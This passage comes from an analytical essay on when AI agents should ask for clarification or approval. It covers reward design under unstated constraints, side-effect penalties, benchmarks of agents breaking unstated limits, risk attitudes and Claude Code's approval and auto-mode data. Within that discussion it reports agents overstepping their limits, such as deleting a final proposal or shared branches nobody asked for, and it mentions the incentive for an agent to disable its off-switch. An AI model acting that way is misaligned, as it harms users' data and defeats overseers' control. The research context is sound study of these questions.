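The 7–39% gain in coverage reported in the abstract is relative. In absolute terms, SAGE-Agent's coverage was 4 percentage points higher than the best alternative's and 17 points higher than the basic agent's. Most of the gain over the basic agent comes from the tool descriptions, since adding them to the prompt raised coverage by 13 points without any calculation of beliefs. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B model, SAGE-Agent led the best alternative by only 2 points.

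The reduction in questions is more convincing. SAGE-Agent asked just over half as many questions as the agent with tool descriptions and got more calls right. It still asked roughly one question per task when the request was complete, although each task also included follow-up requests. In a separate test, the penalty for repetition cut questions by 18–27% and changed the other measures by less than 3%, so most of the questions it removed were probably unnecessary.

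Suri and colleagues also used the beliefs to train models, rewarding a tool call more when the model's belief in it was high and a question more when that belief was low. On When2Call, a test of whether a model should call a tool, ask or refuse, this raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 36.5% to 65.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary rewards reached 45.1%. These results are the best of three training runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* also uses its measure of a question's value as a training reward, instead of rewarding questions just for sounding fluent.

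### What the tool's settings leave out

The published abstract describes the method as "cleanly separating" what the user wants from what the model predicts. This description is too strong, because a language model still has to decide which parameters are unknown. If it reads "old" as closed and fills in that value without comment, the formula treats the parameter as certain. Like Bickford Smith and colleagues' measure, the formula can't detect uncertainty that the model has missed.

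SAGE-Agent also covers fewer of the four reasons than the three-term split. It may check the current state of a system to narrow the options, as with Alex's work number, but in the formal model it chooses only between asking the user and making the call at each step. Its beliefs leave out an unpaid invoice because that isn't a setting of the deletion tool. They also leave out the chance that a migration fails, because the model counts a call as successful if it matches the user's intent, whatever happens afterwards.

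Stakes don't affect how much a question is worth, even when the agent is uncertain. In the example with 20 possible calls, the question about the years was worth nine times as much as the one about the backup because there are more years to choose from, though a wrong answer about the backup could be much worse. ClarifyBench has real cases of this kind. Several of its document tools have a yes-or-no setting for overwriting the original file, and the score counts a lost original the same as any other wrong parameter.

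Suri and colleagues suggest adjusting the stopping threshold to how critical the task is. They write in their appendix that a higher threshold leads to more questions, but in their formula it makes the agent stop asking sooner, so a developer who followed the advice would get fewer questions on the most critical tasks. As with a single confidence score, no threshold would prevent the permanent deletion, because the belief in the call is 1 once the user has settled every parameter.

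## The view that a clear instruction still leaves constraints unsaid

Suppose the user has confirmed that "old" means closed, and the agent has filled in every setting of the deletion tool. Twelve of the 3,100 closed accounts belong to customers who are suing the company. Their records are under a legal hold, so the company must keep them as possible evidence. Nobody has told the agent about the hold. The user would object to deleting these accounts, but the instruction has only one reading, so a check for ambiguous wording would find nothing.

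The hold is an unstated constraint, a limit the user would insist on but did not mention. On this view, an instruction is only evidence of what the user wants, so an agent can be sure what the words mean and still be unsure of the user's preferences. The specification uncertainty of Vashurin and colleagues could in principle cover the hold, since a full statement of the user's intent would include it, but in practice the hold would count only if the model that writes the clarifications happened to include it.

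### The instruction as an observation

The view comes from research on robots that maximise a numerical objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and penalises it for crossing grass. But the robot comes across lava, which Alice hadn't considered. She set no penalty for it, so a robot that takes her objective literally may drive into it.

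Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the objective as an observation about what Alice wants, made with particular surroundings in mind. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that lead to good behaviour in the surroundings they expect. Write w for the weights in Alice's true objective, one for each feature of the world, such as grass or lava. The robot's belief about w after reading the stated objective is then:

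P(w | stated objective) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

- P(w) is the robot's belief before it read the objective.
- φ is the average amount of each feature the robot would meet if it followed the stated objective in the surroundings Alice expected. The product w·φ is how good that behaviour would be by the standard of w.
- β is how skilled the robot takes Alice to be at writing objectives.
- Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ′) for every objective Alice could have written, where φ′ is the behaviour each would have produced. A candidate w therefore gains credit only if the stated objective serves it better than the alternatives would have.

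Alice expected no lava, so the amount of lava is zero in φ and in every φ′. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the fraction. The robot's belief about lava does not change, so her silence gives it no evidence that it may cross lava.

The same reasoning applies to the legal hold. Suppose the agent begins with a 90% belief that the user wants such records kept. If the user was thinking only of ordinary closed accounts, they would have given the same instruction whether or not they wanted the held records kept, so the belief stays at 90%. Suppose instead that the user had a list on screen that marked the twelve held accounts. A user who wanted those records kept would forget to exclude them perhaps one time in twenty, while a user who didn't care would never exclude them. The belief then falls to 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) = 31%. How much the agent should infer from an omission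 therefore depends on what the user had in mind, which the agent often has to guess.

The robot can know that it is uncertain and still act carelessly. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes eight steps. The robot thinks the reward for crossing the lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward values the direct route at −4 and the detour at −8, and it crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −14 for the direct route and −8 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

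In the simulations, this reliably kept the robot out of the lava when it had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. It also helped when the robot had no category for lava and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into the terrains Alice knew about, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

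This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an unexpected pot of gold, which the robot would walk around. They expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. More observations would also help, and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines objectives that a designer wrote separately for several environments. If Alice had also written an objective for a volcanic island, the robot would know more about lava.

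### Preferences inferred from the state of the world

An agent may be able to learn about unstated constraints by looking around. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which you know not to knock down because somebody must have put a lot of effort into building it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into an algorithm. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. The robot considers various preferences θ she might have and works out how likely each makes the present state s₀:

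P(s₀ | θ) = sum, over every past that ends in s₀, of the probability of that past if Alice had preferences θ

If Alice didn't care about vases, many of her likely walks would have broken this one, so finding it intact makes it more likely that her preferences penalise breaking it. The robot finds the preferences θ that best explain the room, combines them with the stated task, giving each a weight, and plans a route. Shah and colleagues compared this method with two others. One follows only the stated task, and the other penalises the robot for making any state of the world harder to reach than it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

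| Situation | Stated task only | Reachability penalty | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A toy train the robot could step on | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A train that needs the robot to use up a battery | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A vase in a part of the room where Alice had no reason to go | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

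The battery case favours inference most clearly. Using a battery is irreversible, so the penalty discourages it, but one battery is already missing and the train is running, which suggests that Alice wants batteries used this way. In the last row, Alice would not have broken the vase whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase is no evidence of her preferences. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it did avoid this vase, because it considered routes that would have taken her past it.

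For the held accounts, the useful evidence is the company's history of deleting accounts. Suppose the company removes closed accounts every year, each clean-up misses an unprotected account 10% of the time, and one closed account has survived three clean-ups. An unprotected account would survive all three with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If 1% of accounts have protection that always works, the probability that this one is protected rises to about 91%. If the company has never deleted anything, we can learn as little from the account's survival as from the vase that Alice never passed.

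Shah and colleagues acknowledge that preferences inferred from the present state can conflict with the task, because those preferences usually favour keeping things as they are and a task usually requires changing something. When the task is deletion, the agent can't keep all 3,100 accounts just because they exist. They suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from what she was careful not to disturb, or telling her about the conflict and asking. Their experiments also gave the robot a complete model of how its small world worked and a ready-made list of features, neither of which an agent in a company's database would have.

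### Choosing which side effects to ask about

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, let the agent ask the user what it may change, but try to limit the number of questions. The agent sorts the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know whether it may change. Until the user answers, it treats the unknown ones as forbidden.

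It then works out which unknown features are worth asking about. For each combination of possible answers, it finds the best permitted plan and notes which features that plan would change. A feature that none of these plans would change is irrelevant, because the answer could not affect what the agent does.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. It doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move a box or open a door. Suppose its plans take these times:

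- Crossing the carpet takes 4 minutes.
- Moving the box and opening the door takes 6 minutes.
- Walking around the box and opening the door takes 9 minutes.
- A long way round takes 15 minutes and changes nothing.

Another box and another door elsewhere in the building appear in none of these plans, so the robot never asks about them. If it may interrupt the user only once, to ask about two features, it compares the possible pairs by their maximum regret, which is the most time it could lose by asking about that pair instead of a better one.

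| Features in the question | Worst case | Time after this question | Time after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only the box and door may change | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | Only the box and door may change | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Box and door | Only the carpet may change | 15 | 4 | 11 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. Permission to move the box would be useless without permission to open the door, which is why the result in the middle row is so poor. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, Zhang and colleagues' method found questions as good as those found by an exhaustive search, and took less time. It outperformed a simpler method by the most when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

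This approach needs a plan already known to be safe, such as the long way round. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), deal with the case where no plan is known to be safe. The agent then asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

An agent that used this method on the 3,100 closed accounts would delete 3,088, leave the twelve under legal hold alone and ask about them. This works only if its model of the database includes legal hold status. Otherwise the twelve look like the rest, and the agent has no reason to ask about them. Worst-case regret also doesn't depend on how likely each answer is, so the agent may use its one question on something the user would almost certainly forbid.

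### Penalising large effects without asking

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) distinguishes redesigning the objective and constraining the agent's actions from a further approach, which is to keep the agent's effects small. This needs no questions and no guess about what the user cares about. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a version called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some extra goals that it does not pursue, and the agent loses reward for changing how well it could achieve them:

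adjusted reward = task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on extra goal i after it either acts or does nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the task is worth 1, λ is 0.67, and the extra goals are to write a sales history, to email current customers and to answer a court's request for records. If the agent did nothing, it could achieve a value of 10 on each goal. Permanently deleting the accounts leaves values of 2, 10 and 0, so the penalty is 0.67 × 18/30 = 0.40. Archiving them leaves values of 9, 10 and 9, so the penalty is only 0.04. If archiving counts as doing the task, the agent prefers it, even though it knows nothing about legal holds.

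The extra goals don't have to be well chosen. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in five small simulated worlds, and as few as five goals were enough. An agent with the full method finished its task without pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner or bumping into a person, and it left its off-switch working. The formula penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise says that penalising both helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

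The method fails when the user wants a large effect. If the law requires the company to erase the accounts, the penalty counts against the erasure the user asked for, and with λ above 1.67 the agent in the example would do nothing instead. Shah and colleagues make this objection to impact penalties in general. The method can also miss a small but important effect. Erasing one held record out of 3,100 barely changes what the agent could do for most goals, but it might lose the company a lawsuit. Asking the user would resolve both cases, if the agent knew to ask.

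### Tests with language-model agents

The robots in these studies had only the information their designers gave them. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and might be expected to have learned that companies keep evidence. Recent tests suggest that agents often fail to use such knowledge.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks. In each, the user made a simple request but left some requirements unstated. One request is to delete old documents to free up space. The user obviously doesn't mean active projects or files without a backup, but the largest old files may be just those. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks. On the 56 tasks with a risk of irreversible harm, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 50.0%, while open-weight models scored between about 5% and 32%,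 most of them below 25%.

The requests in this test were not typical, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The agents had no way to ask the user, but they could have looked for the missing information. The researchers examined 156 partly successful attempts in which that information was available, and a common failure was to act on the initial state without exploring further. In the example of the closed accounts, an agent making this mistake would run the deletion without opening a record, where it would have seen the hold.

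Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested newer models on 48 computer tasks. They wrote a complete version of each task, plus versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and tools, in 20,160 runs. Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced it by only 2.1 points, but they reduced the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73.0 points.

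The agent could not have known some of those rules, since Huang and colleagues applied the same rules whether or not the agent had seen them. The 73 points therefore measure how often harm follows when nobody states a limit, even if a sensible agent would not have foreseen it. Huang and colleagues also estimated that if users had answered the questions agents asked, the agents would have finished many of the unfinished tasks but still broken most of the same constraints.

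Agents can also do more than the user authorised. *HINTBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to delete one old draft and deletes the final proposal as well. Careful wording may not be enough to prevent this. *ScopeBench* (2026) stated limits such as "do not create a new account" in either a casual message or a formal document, and found no significant difference in how often agents broke them.

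### Would the agent ever stop asking?

Almost anything might be an unstated constraint. The user may want to keep the twelve held accounts, the sales statistics that depend on closed accounts, or, for sentimental reasons, the account of the company's first customer. Shah and colleagues connect this with the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of having to specify everything that stays the same as well as what changes. An agent that asked about every possibility would never delete anything, and its user would soon stop reading the questions.

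The method of Zhang and colleagues partly answers this objection, because the agent asks a question only if the answer could change its plan. Deleting accounts doesn't affect the office printers, so the agent never asks about them. But many relevant questions would remain, most of them about remote possibilities, and the agent has to use probabilities and losses to narrow them further. With the introduction's losses of 1,000 for deleting the wrong accounts and 5 for asking a question, not asking about a constraint that has a one in 10,000 chance of existing has an expected loss of only 0.1, so the question isn't worth asking.

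A default can make a question unnecessary even when a constraint is likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the user wants the held accounts kept, and wrongly keeping them has a loss of 2 because somebody must delete them later. Deleting them has an expected loss of 900, and asking has a loss of 5. Skipping them and mentioning it afterwards has an expected loss of only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the agent should do that. If a regulator had ordered the company to erase all closed accounts by midnight, wrongly skipping them might have a loss of 800. Skipping them would then have an expected loss of 0.1 × 800 = 80, and the agent should ask.

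The test results are a reason not to rely entirely on the model to supply the defaults. A company can write down the common ones once, such as never deleting records under legal hold. The AM-Bench results support this, because compliance fell by 73 points and so must have been at least 73% when the task stated its constraints in full.

An agent can also look up context without interrupting anybody. The search needn't go on forever, because the agent can stop once it has inspected the records it is about to change and whatever depends on them. This would find a hold marked on the account, but not one that exists only in a lawyer's email.

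These replies refute the claim that the agent would never stop asking, but they all assume that somebody has thought of the constraint or that the agent can find a trace of it. When neither is true, the penalty on large effects can still help where questions can't. An agent that archives the accounts for thirty days doesn't need to have heard of legal holds, because the lawyer still has a month to object.

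## The view that stakes should decide, even when nothing is uncertain

Some people think an agent should stop before any grave and permanent action, however clear the request and however good its information. On this view, whether to defer depends on the size of the possible loss and the chance of undoing it, and much less on the kind of doubt. The view applies even when the agent knows the exact odds or is certain of the result. A reversible substitute, such as archiving accounts for thirty days, doesn't help if the law or the user requires real deletion.

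### A gamble at known odds

Suppose the company can migrate its records in two ways. The free method fails 2% of the time, and repairing the damage would cost $10,000. A paid service costs $250 and never fails. The free method has an expected cost of 0.02 × 10,000 = $200, so an agent that minimises expected cost will choose it. The user might reasonably prefer to pay the $250.

Learning more about the migration wouldn't settle this. What the agent lacks is the user's acceptance of the risk.

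Minimising expected cost makes sense for a choice that comes up often. Over 1,000 migrations, the free route costs $200,000 on average and the paid service $250,000, and the free route has only about an 11% chance of costing more. A company with one migration tonight will pay either nothing or $10,000 on the free route, so the average may not reassure it.

The agent could account for how much a large loss would harm the company. If the value of money grows with its logarithm, so that each halving of the company's funds does equal harm, a company with $20,000 should buy the service and one with $100,000 should take the free route. The agent then needs to know how much money the company has, which is an ordinary fact it can look up.

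But attitudes to risk don't depend only on wealth. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who both like one restaurant more than twice as much as another. Their favorite takes no reservations, and each person has a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries his luck, while Kate books the other restaurant. They agree about the odds and about how good each dinner would be, and differ only in how they weigh the chance of failure.

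Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, one of the theories that Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, puts a number on this difference. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value. A more cautious person might have r(p) = p². For the free route, r(0.98) is then 0.9604 and the value is −10,000 + 0.9604 × 10,000 = −$396, so that person would pay $250 to avoid the risk.

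People's preferences often don't fit expected utility. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is how much a person values each sum, with u(0) = 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller, so no values of u can explain both. Clatterbuck and colleagues also cite experiments by Holt and Laury (2002) in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13–29% were risk-neutral. An agent that minimised expected cost would therefore gamble more than most of its users.

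### Whose attitude to risk should govern

Clatterbuck and colleagues take three possible answers from Thoma (2023). The agent might have to adopt the user's attitude to risk, it might be free to use any reasonable attitude, or some outside standard might require a particular one. They think the choice depends on what the agent is for. An agent that writes emails in the user's name is the user's proxy and should take the risks the user would take. An "off-the-shelf tool" is more like a pension plan, where the customer picks one of a few published levels of risk and leaves the individual investments to the provider. A migration agent could be either. It would buy the service for a cautious user if it were a proxy, while as a tool it might have a published rule that it never risks more than $5,000 without approval.

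An agent often won't know its user's attitude to risk. Buchak's Risk Principle recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude until one knows the person's actual attitude. In her example, a driver finds that the back seatbelts in a carpool are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but not to fix the seatbelts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk. By analogy, an agent would need approval for the free route but not for the paid one.

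Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that it is always safer to err on the side of caution, because caution can also deprive people of gains. They cite an investment company's illustration in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grew to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in an aggressive one. In the migration, the cautious route also spends $250 of the user's money, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) counts direct spending as a side effect, just like deleting files. So neither route is an obvious default, and the agent has some reason to ask about both.

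The agent may be able to predict the user's answer, perhaps because the user has faced this choice twenty times and always taken the free route. If the agent lacked only knowledge of the user's attitude, it can go ahead, and the case was one of doubt about preferences, much like an unstated constraint. But if the user has a right to decide which risks to run, a good prediction isn't enough. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. Someone who thinks attitudes to risk are only a means to good results will say that the client has lost nothing, while someone who thinks they matter in themselves will say that the adviser took something from the client, even though the client is now richer.

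### When the agent is sure of the request and the result

Does the agent still have a reason to stop when the stakes are high but it knows exactly what the user wants and what deleting the accounts will do?

Permanence alone isn't a reason to defer. Keeping an option open is useful only if somebody might later want to use it, so permanent deletion is no worse than archiving if nobody will ever want these accounts back. If somebody might, the agent isn't as certain of the consequences as the example assumes.

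A defender of the stakes view can reply that grave decisions belong to people, whatever the agent knows. If an agent correctly guesses that you would sign a contract, you still haven't signed it. But in this example, the user already decided when they told the agent to delete these accounts, knowing that it could not restore them. The user's authority over the decision explains why the agent needs an instruction, but it doesn't obviously explain why the agent needs the same instruction twice.

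There are other cases in which authority does give an agent a reason to stop without any doubt about the request or the result:

- The user may not be entitled to decide alone. If company policy requires the database administrator to sign for permanent deletions, the agent needs the signature even if it is sure that the administrator would agree.
- The user and the agent may have agreed in advance that it would pause before doing anything permanent.
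- The agent may have chosen the deletion itself, as a step towards something else the user wanted. It could be right that this is the best step, and the user still would not have decided to take it.

High stakes explain why people make such arrangements for some actions and not others. People don't want to approve every minor action, such as renaming a file.

Responsibility is a second possible reason. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss Robert Sparrow's argument that autonomous machines create "responsibility gaps", because neither the developer nor the user controls what the machine does, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. They prefer Sven Nyholm's reply that a machine usually acts together with people who supervise it, and those people can be responsible. They suppose that the passenger in a Tesla that crashed in 2016 had instructions to supervise the car and could take over, so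 it could make sense to hold the passenger accountable. They suppose that the passenger in a Google car that crashed the same year could not supervise it, so at least part of the responsibility falls on Google.

Asking for approval makes the user's position more like that of the Tesla's passenger. However, a user who gave an explicit instruction is already responsible for the deletion, so again it isn't clear what a second request adds. Approval could also be used to shift blame. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers could protect themselves from legal liability in ways that are still morally risky. On the account of responsibility they use, a person is fully accountable only if they understand why the action matters, and approving a message without reading it would do little to meet that condition.

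The rival explanation is that approval protects against uncertainty the agent fails to recognize. An agent that reports 100% confidence will sometimes be wrong about the accounts or about what the user cares about. With the introduction's losses of 1,000 for a wrong deletion and 5 for interrupting the user, approval by a careful user is worthwhile if more than 0.5% of the agent's "certain" deletions are mistakes. If the loss from a wrong deletion were 1,000,000, that threshold would fall to one in 200,000. The agent can't learn its error rate from its own confidence, so somebody has to estimate the rate from past results or choose a rule without knowing it.

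The two explanations have different implications for an agent with a perfect record, such as one that has made a million permanent deletions without anyone regretting them. If approval is only insurance, the company can drop it. If the administrator has the right to decide, the agent still needs the signature until the administrator gives that right away. Insurance better explains why an agent should ask a user to confirm a clear instruction, while authority better explains why the administrator has to sign.

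### How people decide whether to ask

The stakes view also includes the claim that a sensible assistant asks more when mistakes would have worse consequences. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this. They expected uncertainty to matter most when acting wrongly would have serious consequences.

In the first experiment, 125 people read scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either two or four drinks in each of two categories, such as cocktails and soft drinks. Customers were either equally likely to want each category or almost certain to want one of them. Participants could list everything, list one category or ask what the customer wanted. The drawback of a long answer was the effort of giving it.

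When the full list was long, the odds of asking a question were nearly five times as high under high uncertainty as under low uncertainty. When the list was short, uncertainty made no clear difference to the number of questions, and people who were unsure tended to list everything instead of asking.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which is how much a person expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information:

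expected regret = average over the possible goals of (value of the best response to that goal − value of the response chosen now)

This regret equals the value of information from a source that settles the matter. In their fitted model, a response that exactly meets the customer's goal is worth 1, and a full list is worth 0.32 less if it is long and 0.11 less if it is short. The bartender can always give the full list, so regret can't exceed those amounts. With a long list, regret is 0.32 under high uncertainty and 0.17 under low uncertainty, when naming the likelier category is the better choice. With a short list, it is 0.11 at either level of uncertainty. Putting the average fitted values into their formula gives question rates of about 62%, 49% and 44% for these three cases. Versions of the model that ignored list length or uncertainty fitted the answers worse, although the full model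 didn't reproduce every pattern in them.

The second experiment is closer to an agent's situation. Another 120 people (two were excluded) read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to act, ask or do something else. The scene had one, two or three cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet hardly matters, but in a higher-stakes scene the participant might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

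The presence of uncertainty affected the ratings much more than high stakes did. Adding a second option raised ratings for asking by about 20 points and lowered ratings for acting by about 26. Adding a third left ratings for asking flat and lowered ratings for acting by another 8. Higher stakes raised ratings for asking by only about 4.5 points and lowered ratings for acting by about 6.6.

The evidence that stakes and uncertainty interact as predicted is also weaker here. Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the ratings for asking by 21 points when the stakes were high and by 19 when they were low, and the margins of error overlap widely. The study also doesn't test the purest form of the stakes view, because when there was only one door, participants could ask which door the speaker meant or why they should obey, but couldn't ask "Are you sure you want me to break it down?"

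Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted the regret model only to the first experiment. They point out that a long answer wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and that there is "no obvious common currency" for the two losses. The figures of 1,000 and 5 in the deletion example assume that there is one. A defender of fixed rules could say that developers should therefore write down which actions need approval, instead of leaving each agent to make up its own figures.

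### What developers tell their agents to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules of this kind. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, cited here in its October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update, mainly about other matters, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another in October 2026, so the current wording may differ. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* covers the narrower case of an agent that runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. In auto mode, a second model checks the riskier actions in place of the user.

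| Source | Rule | Reasons it invokes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | If the user's goals are unclear, keep down the irreversible costs of a misunderstanding | Unclear instruction and high stakes |
| OpenAI | Make a backup and do a trial run before an irreversible step | Missing knowledge, chance and high stakes |
| OpenAI | Stay within the agreed limits, even if exceeding them seems to help the user | Authority, whatever the doubt |
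| Anthropic, constitution | Don't undermine human oversight, even when confident | Missing knowledge or flawed values that the model can't see |
| Anthropic, auto mode | Block the deletion of shared branches after a request to "clean up old branches" | Unclear instruction and high stakes |

OpenAI's rule about agreed limits most clearly bases deference on authority, because only the user or developer can widen the limits. They cover the agent's sub-goals, acceptable side effects and the points at which it must pause. In OpenAI's deletion example, deferring is more like insurance against mistakes. A user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show a list first and to archive the emails, because deletion could be hard to undo "if I make a mistake".

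The constitution also warns that a model could have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it, because training is still imperfect. This is an argument against resisting people who try to check or stop the model, and doesn't by itself require approval for an ordinary deletion. But the constitution also says that clear rules make most sense when errors are severe or when individual judgement may not be reliable enough. Either condition could justify a rule that an agent must always stop before a permanent action, even when it feels no doubt.

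In the branches example, from Anthropic's log of incidents, the agent deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Asking the user to confirm first might have helped for several reasons at once, which is probably typical of real cases.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that a system has to judge consent separately from danger. The checking model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite its history.

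### Approvals that nobody reads

Requests for approval work only if people read them. OpenAI warns that asking about trivial actions could train users to confirm everything. Anthropic's data suggest this has already happened. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

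A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

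Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than with their own files. The company's data from real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the harm.

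Still, the fall within sessions is hard to dismiss, and it weakens the case for approval as insurance. If users catch only 13.6% of mistakes, approval is worth having only when the error rate is above 5 / (0.136 × 1,000), or about 3.7%, instead of 0.5%. If they catch 5%, that threshold rises to 10%. An agent that asks about everything therefore makes approval less protective for the few actions where it matters.

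This objection applies more to frequent requests than to the stakes view, which would reserve requests for grave actions. People do seem to pay attention to some requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are presumably about how to write the program rather than danger, but they show that users will read a proposal and say no.

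An automatic check could provide much of the protection that careless approval doesn't, but it can't replace the administrator's sign-off unless the administrator has agreed to let it decide. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

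## Can the reasons be measured separately?

An agent needs to distinguish doubts it should ask the user about from doubts it should resolve by looking something up. Defenders of a single confidence score can agree that this difference matters but doubt that anyone can measure it. The dispute is mainly about whether unclear instructions, missing knowledge and chance can be measured separately. High stakes are easier to separate, because a developer can list irreversible commands without measuring the agent's doubt.

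### Two scores in nearly the same order

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) published the first benchmark for this question. They reimplemented a wide range of existing methods and tested them on ImageNet. No method produced a pair of scores in which one responded only to chance and the other only to missing knowledge. Isolating one source of uncertainty was also harder than predicting errors in general, which the methods already did nearly as well as possible.

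Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the aleatoric and epistemic scores in that benchmark had rank correlations of at least 0.78. A rank correlation of 1 means two scores put the pictures in exactly the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. If an agent's scores for chance and ignorance had nearly the same order, an agent following the rule "look it up when ignorance is high" would often check the billing system about matters of pure chance.

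Mucsányi and colleagues took the high correlations as a sign that the measures had failed to separate ignorance from chance. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the true quantities may also be correlated. For example, a company's oldest accounts might have both the patchiest records and the least predictable owners. Even perfect measures of ignorance and chance would then rise together.

To check this, we need the true quantities, which we can get if many people have labelled the same input. In CIFAR-10H, about fifty people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. Suppose 60% of them call a blurry animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, while a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. If we treat the people's answers as the true probabilities, the aleatoric part is the entropy of 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.97 bits. The epistemic part is the network's excess risk, 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.1)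 = 0.45 bits. Paplhám and colleagues calculated both parts for real networks on CIFAR-10H and found a correlation of 0.87. A correlation of 0.78 between two estimates is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are bad.

They propose a stricter test, which is whether having two estimates leads to better decisions than having one. Suppose a system may refuse some inputs and has to keep both its average risk and its average excess risk under set limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule accepts an input when the following sum is below a cut-off:

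(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic

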